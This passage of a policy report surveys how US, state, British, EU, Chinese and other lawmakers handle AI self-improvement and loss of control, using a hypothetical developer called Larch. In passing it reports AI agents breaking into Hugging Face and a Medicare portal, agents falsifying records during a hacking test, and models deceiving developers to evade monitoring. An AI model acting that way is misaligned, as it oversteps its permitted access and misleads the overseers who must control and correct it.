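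Lieu wants the kill-switch bill passed in the same weeks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to it. The bill also would not cover a model that a developer keeps to itself and uses to build the next one.

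On 1 December, with a month left in the congressional term, a House Science subcommittee held a hearing on how AI is, in the words of the hearing's title, "improving American lives and advancing discovery" (House Science Committee, *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing*, 2026). The outgoing majority had not adopted the emergency schedule that many Democrats wanted.

### The Congress that meets in January

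Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Jeffries is due to become Speaker. Democrats also gain the power to compel testimony and documents. In *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, Hendrix and Jackson (2026) expect them to use it widely. A subpoena does not require the president's signature, and it could obtain some of what OpenAI and Anthropic have so far disclosed only by choice, such as the records of incidents that METR has not examined.

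Passing a federal law usually takes Republican votes. If every member votes along party lines, Senate Democrats are four votes short of the 60 they need to end debate on most bills. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House. Some Republicans share the worry about AI. At the April roundtable, Eli Crane of Arizona asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", the Associated Press reported. But voting against a president of their own party would be much harder for them than raising such concerns.

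Given these numbers, modest bills are more likely to pass. Cruz said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk. Whitesides, Moran and Don Beyer have started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen House members, who plan to help write bills and respond quickly to incidents. Lieu, who becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat in January, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

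Proposals more likely to pass have also begun to address AI self-improvement. Trahan is rewriting the Frontier Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, though Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and she may go ahead without him. Losing her Republican partner would matter a great deal in the Senate, though little in the House. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed that developers report "unsafe recursive self-improvement" among other serious incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, wants to ban recursive self-improvement.

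Sanders intends to reintroduce his ban on superintelligence in January. In a Senate speech on 2 December he called AI a "national emergency" and a threat to "the very future existence of the human race". Common Dreams (2026) reports that he admitted that his critics might be right and that AI might develop safely without new laws, but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry." He compared AI companies with toy makers and restaurants, which officials shut down when their products make people ill.

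The comparison supports inspections, since nobody thinks a restaurant should be the only judge of its own kitchen, but it supports a ban less well. A health inspector closes one restaurant after finding a fault, while Sanders would pause advanced development at every company before anyone has shown that a particular system is uncontrollable. He could answer that waiting for proof is acceptable when the risk is food poisoning but not when it is extinction. That answer's strength depends on how likely one thinks extinction is and on the downsides of a pause. He did not discuss those downsides in the passages reported. He expects to chair the Senate committee on health, education and labour, where he could hold hearings, but he would not control the Commerce Committee.

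### Whether Congress will override the states

A federal law that preempted state rules and put little in their place could leave AI less regulated than no federal law would. After the Senate rejected the moratorium on state laws in 2025, the administration sought a similar result without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and withheld some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that would treat some state AI laws as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation.

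None of these is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor an agency can cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The threat of lawsuits may still have had some effect. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department.

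Supporters of one national rule say that fifty different state rules would hurt small companies most. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House subcommittee in January that a patchwork of state laws favours "deep-pocketed" technology companies that can afford to comply, according to the Tech Policy Press transcript. This is a serious argument against state laws that apply to every business using AI, but it has less force against laws on frontier models, which exempt small companies.

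The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), $561 billion of this, more than nine-tenths, would be extra tax revenue. That revenue depends on the group's assumption that preemption would speed up AI adoption.

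The Frontier Act, as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it, would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the frontier laws that states have passed. Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead make the federal standards a minimum, overriding only weaker state laws. Lieu also says he would reject a bill that makes federal standards a maximum. With a federal minimum, someone would still have to decide which law is stronger when, for example, a state requires faster reports but fewer audits.

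Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, criticised an earlier idea of preempting states for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a panel on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He still thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave matters such as fraud and children's safety to the states. Under that division, AI self-improvement would be a federal subject. But Congress has not regulated it, so preempting the states now would remove the only binding rules there are.

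### What state law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and they must publish a report on each new model before releasing it.

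The law applies to AI self-improvement through its provisions on companies' internal use of models. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

Larch, the hypothetical developer, has an unreleased model that is helping to design the next one. If Larch earns enough to count as a large developer, it must describe how it manages the danger of that work and tell the state what its assessments found. It does not need permission for the work, can judge the danger acceptable, and does not have to disclose how much of its research is led by AI. The law does not mention AI self-improvement, so Larch would have to discuss it only as a possible cause of a catastrophe.

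Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to produce it. It is debatable whether this covers agents that falsified records during a test of their hacking skills.

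The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about 14 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $36.5 billion a year. The law probably works more through publicity and whistleblower protection than through fines, since employees have something specific to report if a company ignores its own published framework. That protection mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage these risks, so a researcher who builds models might not qualify.

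New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. It also covers developers' internal use of their models. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. Faster reports would help officials respond to a runaway AI agent. But New York, like California, regulates AI self-improvement only as one possible source of catastrophic risk and does not limit how much research AI may do.

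Other state proposals concern who checks the companies. California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state to approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers that obtained a certificate would get some legal protection. AB 1405, from the same year, began as a plan to make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and meet standards of conduct. Neither bill began as a limit on AI self-improvement, but most of the limits that members of Congress have proposed could not work without independent auditors who are accountable to the state, because outsiders cannot otherwise see how a company uses its models internally.

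More states may follow. Fiefia plans to reintroduce a Utah bill he withdrew earlier in 2026. Under it, AI companies would have to make their safety protocols public and tell the state about incidents, and they could not punish staff who reveal problems. In November Democrats won full control of six more state governments, and they now hold 30 governorships. But many of their candidates campaigned on data centres and digital surveillance, so it is uncertain how many will spend their first session on what happens inside AI laboratories.

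## Parliaments and governments outside the United States

Most of the companies trying to automate AI research are American. Other governments can set conditions for selling a model in their countries, but they have much less power over how a developer in California uses its models internally. Their parliaments also work differently from Congress. In Britain, the government usually controls the parliamentary timetable, so one minister's opinion of a bill can matter more than the backing of a dozen sponsors.

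### The Lords debates of January 2026

The House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British Parliament, debated superintelligence twice in January 2026, eight months before Jacob Coxon's resignation alarmed Congress. In such debates, peers speak for a few minutes each, a minister replies, and nobody votes. The peers who opened the debates both thanked ControlAI for its support.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, began on 8 January by citing a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, about autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), Fairfax said that AI companies were developing machines that could "autonomously improve themselves". He asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent anyone from building it in Britain, and champion an international ban.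 Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick, from the governing Labour Party, cited a warning by Anthropic's chief scientist that humans might lose control once AI systems could improve themselves without help.

Other peers saw the danger elsewhere. Baroness Kidron, an independent, said AI would evade control because people had designed systems in which "no one is responsible", and she worried more about Britain's dependence on American technology. Baroness Bennett, a Green, doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence.

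Baroness Harding, a Conservative, wanted an inquiry into advanced AI modelled on a precedent from medicine. In the early 1980s, a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos more than 14 days old. Nobody could then keep an embryo alive for more than a couple of days, so the committee had set the limit before the technology reached it. But the rule must have succeeded partly because days are easy to count, and the share of AI research done by machines is hard to measure.

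The minister, Lord Leong, said some experts thought AGI was possible by 2030 and that Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) had tested more than 30 advanced models. He did not mention self-improvement. He said most AI should be regulated at the point of use, by the bodies that already oversee fields such as health or finance. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether this gave "a free pass to general AI developers". Leong replied that the government was still working out at what level to regulate, and that he personally thought covering everything in one bill would be very difficult.

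Regulating AI at the point of use is poorly suited to AI self-improvement. A model used only to help design its successor is not used in areas such as medicine or lending, so no existing regulator has an obvious reason to inspect it.

#### A moratorium

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened the second debate on 29 January by asking what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. Of the ten peers who spoke before the minister, five supported a moratorium or a prohibition, and five opposed one or doubted it would work.

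Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, gave the clearest account of AI self-improvement in either debate. In the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), he described a system that "recursively improves its own algorithms and designs better successors" so quickly that people cannot intervene. He concluded that a moratorium was the only hope. Lord Patel, an independent, agreed that "recursive" superintelligence would be the point of greatest danger, but he thought moratoriums would fail because governments could not enforce them. He preferred national rules and cooperation with other countries.

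Lord Markham, a Conservative, argued that superintelligence would take far fewer resources to build than a nuclear weapon and would be much easier to hide, so a one-sided ban would help North Korea or terrorists. Three weeks earlier, his colleague Lord Goldsmith had said nearly the opposite, that the most advanced systems depend on massive data centres and on chips that only a few machines can make. Goldsmith's description fits the leading models of 2026 better, but Markham's may fit later ones if automated research reduces the computing power needed for a given capability. In that case, a ban would be easier to verify now than in a few years.

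Supporters also cited treaties that countries had concluded in difficult times. Clement-Jones said that every country had signed the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, within two years. In fact, the last countries did not ratify it until 2009. Manufacturers were also developing substitutes for the chemicals it restricted, whereas a company that gives up superintelligence has nothing equivalent to sell.

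Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, did not commit to a moratorium. She repeated that regulators should deal with AI at the point of use, and said the AI Security Institute gave priority to tracking capabilities that could help AI evade human control. She would not speculate about legislation. Clement-Jones complained that the government had promised binding rules in July 2024 but had produced neither a consultation nor a draft.

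Lord Tarassenko, an independent, thought a moratorium could not be enforced. Because the institute can test a model only if the company agrees, he asked the government to consider giving the institute a legal basis and compelling companies to open their models for testing. Five days later, Baroness Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence to arrive. The government replied that experts disagreed but some expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

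### Emergency power over data centres

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, then tried to add an emergency power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already going through Parliament. The bill updates the security duties of services such as energy, water and health, and extends them to data centres. Sobel's clause, which ControlAI helped prepare, had eleven other sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives, the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and the independents.

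UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026) gives the full text. A minister could order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in it, if three conditions were met:

1. Something had compromised an important network.
2. An AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise.
3. The compromise carried a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

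The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and a company could challenge the order in the High Court. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment and rehearse for emergencies. The rehearsals may be the most useful part, since operators who have never practised a shutdown could lose hours in a real one.

The clause does not mention AI self-improvement. It also covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services, so it would be unlikely to apply to an internal model used only by the staff of Larch, the hypothetical developer. Even if Larch trained that model in a British data centre, the minister could not act until some other AI system had caused an emergency.

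The clause discussed in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* would require a report every six months on possible causes of emergencies, including AI that can escape human oversight and upend international stability. It names "superintelligent AI" as one example of such systems, and no other part of the clause depends on the phrase. The paper therefore overstates the text when it says that the clause defines superintelligence and could be the first law to do so.

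The House of Commons debated the clause on 16 June. According to Hansard (2026), the official record, the minister said the bill already let the government issue directions when a compromised network threatened national security. Such a direction could require an organisation "to cease using and isolate an AI model". That would protect a hospital from a rogue model, but the developer could keep training it. Sobel asked for a meeting on the matter. MPs did not vote on his clause, and the bill went to the Lords the same day.

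Clement-Jones proposed a kill switch there too. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported the peers' call for emergency powers on 7 September, after several American companies had disclosed break-ins by their models. The government resisted, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" (quoted in Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*). This reply exaggerates the proposal, which was meant for emergencies. But a shutdown could itself do serious harm, because banks and public services may depend on the same data centre as the malfunctioning model.

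### The British government's change of approach

On 14 September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A government update on AI policy a week earlier had listed no bill on the most advanced models. Tarassenko meanwhile turned his January request into three amendments to the cybersecurity bill. The amendments would give the AI Security Institute legal powers, and Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* links them to the breach of Hugging Face. It also reports that the government rejected another peer's plan for a single cybersecurity regulator.

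The government then took a partial step of its own on 19 October, tabling an amendment that would help officials understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Detailed regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes a much broader power. If a British energy company or data centre uses an AI model, she writes, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it is based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, test its systems or make it run tests, and impose sanctions if it refused. If she is right, a cybersecurity bill would introduce Britain's first compulsory testing of advanced AI.

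Smith accepted that the government has a role in reducing AI risks, but objected that Parliament would have barely a day to examine the clause. She also feared that Britain would get new models later. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

Dependence on foreign models also limits what any British law can achieve. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, pointed out in the June debate that the US government had recently withdrawn foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). If a British minister threatened to exclude an American developer, the US government might already have cut off British access to its models.

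The power Smith describes would apply to Larch if a British energy company used its public model. It is less clear that officials could demand to see the stronger model, because no British company uses it. The government says its purpose is to prevent security incidents, and it has not proposed any limit on automated AI research.

### The European Union's earlier rules

The European Union had binding rules for the most capable models before any of the events that alarmed Congress. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a product safety law, and legislators extended it to general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. Since 2 August 2025, the act has placed extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce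 the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

The act's articles do not explicitly list loss of control among these risks. Its recitals, which explain the law's purpose but create no duties, refer to problems in keeping AI aligned with human intentions and to models that train other models.

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, and Yoshua Bengio chaired one working group. Companies that sign the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code says people might lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model because it improves itself or because it autonomously creates or improves other AI systems. It also lists the ability to automate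 AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider.

The code mentioned AI self-improvement about a year before members of Congress wrote bills about it. The code covers both a system that changes itself and one that builds a successor, while some of the American bills cover only one of these.

Under the code, a developer must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and may not proceed if a model exceeds it. The Commission's AI Office can question the developer's reasoning. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The act also binds companies that do not sign, and they must show the Commission another way of complying.

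The act let the Commission start fining these developers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that takes in $36.5 billion a year, 3% is about $1.1 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

The act is again weakest on internal use. It exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market. Another recital says that the duties should not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product to others and do not affect people's rights. Larch could argue that its stronger model is purely internal, and the Commission could answer that Larch cannot make its next product without that model. The Commission's answer becomes stronger as AI does more of the research, but no court has settled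 the question.

### Canada and Australia

Canada's Parliament has held hearings on superintelligence, at which Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre testified, and some of its members support an international ban. Canada's main attempt at an AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, had lapsed earlier, in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session. The bill targeted "high-impact" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and would have needed substantial changes to deal with AI self-improvement.

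Australia's concern arose from a domestic incident in which an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A parliamentary hearing took place on 6 October 2026. Legislators can easily recognise access to a health portal as a harm because privacy and computer-crime laws already cover it. For the same reason, the incident does not by itself lead to a law on AI self-improvement. The Australian government had proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws and a new safety institute.

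### China and its dialogue with Washington

Chinese officials also wrote about loss of control before the alarm in the United States. The government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 said that AI should always remain under human control. In September 2024, a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, replicate itself, and try to seize control from humans. A second version in 2025 made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

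The framework, like Biden's executive order, refers to self-replication, which is different from self-improvement. It is also guidance, so a developer that ignores it does not break a law. China's binding rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, expressly exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. The rules would therefore not cover a Chinese laboratory that used an unreleased model to build the next one.

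The United States and China agreed to talk about AI after Presidents Trump and Xi met. On 25 September, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. Beijing's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American title is not evidence that the talks are about superintelligence in the technical sense.

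An incident channel could still be useful. If AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese bank, the US government could use it to explain quickly that no person had ordered the attack. But the government would first have to know about the attack, and the developer might be as slow to notice as OpenAI was in July. The channel would not slow automated research in either country. Members of Congress who oppose limits because of China would need an agreement that inspectors could verify, and neither government has announced one.

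### International bodies

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. The council can adopt resolutions that bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto them, and a limit on AI would affect developers in those two countries most. The UN General Assembly has also created a scientific panel on AI and a forum where governments discuss it. These may give diplomats a common set of facts, but they cannot make rules for companies.

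In the January debate, Lloyd mentioned the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which she called the world's first international agreement on AI. The treaty binds the countries that ratify it, but it excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A country could therefore comply while its laboratories automated AI research.

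### From awareness to binding rules

Public concern about extinction is a poor predictor of which governments have acted. British parliamentarians debated superintelligence repeatedly, and many of them signed ControlAI's statement, but by late October 2026 Britain still had no law on the most advanced models. The European Union had one because its legislature was already considering a large AI bill when concern about general-purpose models grew. Specialists could then add detail to the code of practice without a separate political fight over extinction. This fits Kingdon's theory that proposals are more likely to succeed if they are ready before a policy window opens.

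The cybersecurity bill gave Britain a similar opportunity. Sobel and Clement-Jones tried to use it, but the government rejected their versions before tabling its own. When ministers want a law, a British government with a majority faces fewer obstacles to passing it than a bill's sponsors do in Congress, so campaigners gain more from winning the support of one minister than from adding a hundredth backbencher.

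A drawback of using an existing bill is that the new danger has to fit the bill's original purpose. The EU built its act around products on the market, and Britain's bill protects networks from attack. Both can cover a model that customers use, but a model that stays inside a laboratory and helps build its successor is either a borderline case or not covered. California's SB 53, written for frontier developers from the start, covers internal use more directly but has weaker penalties.

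The EU can demand information from American companies that want European customers, and Britain may soon do the same. Foreign regulators can therefore learn about AI self-improvement even if Congress does nothing. They have much less power to stop it, since a developer could withhold its newest model from Europe and keep using it for research in the United States.
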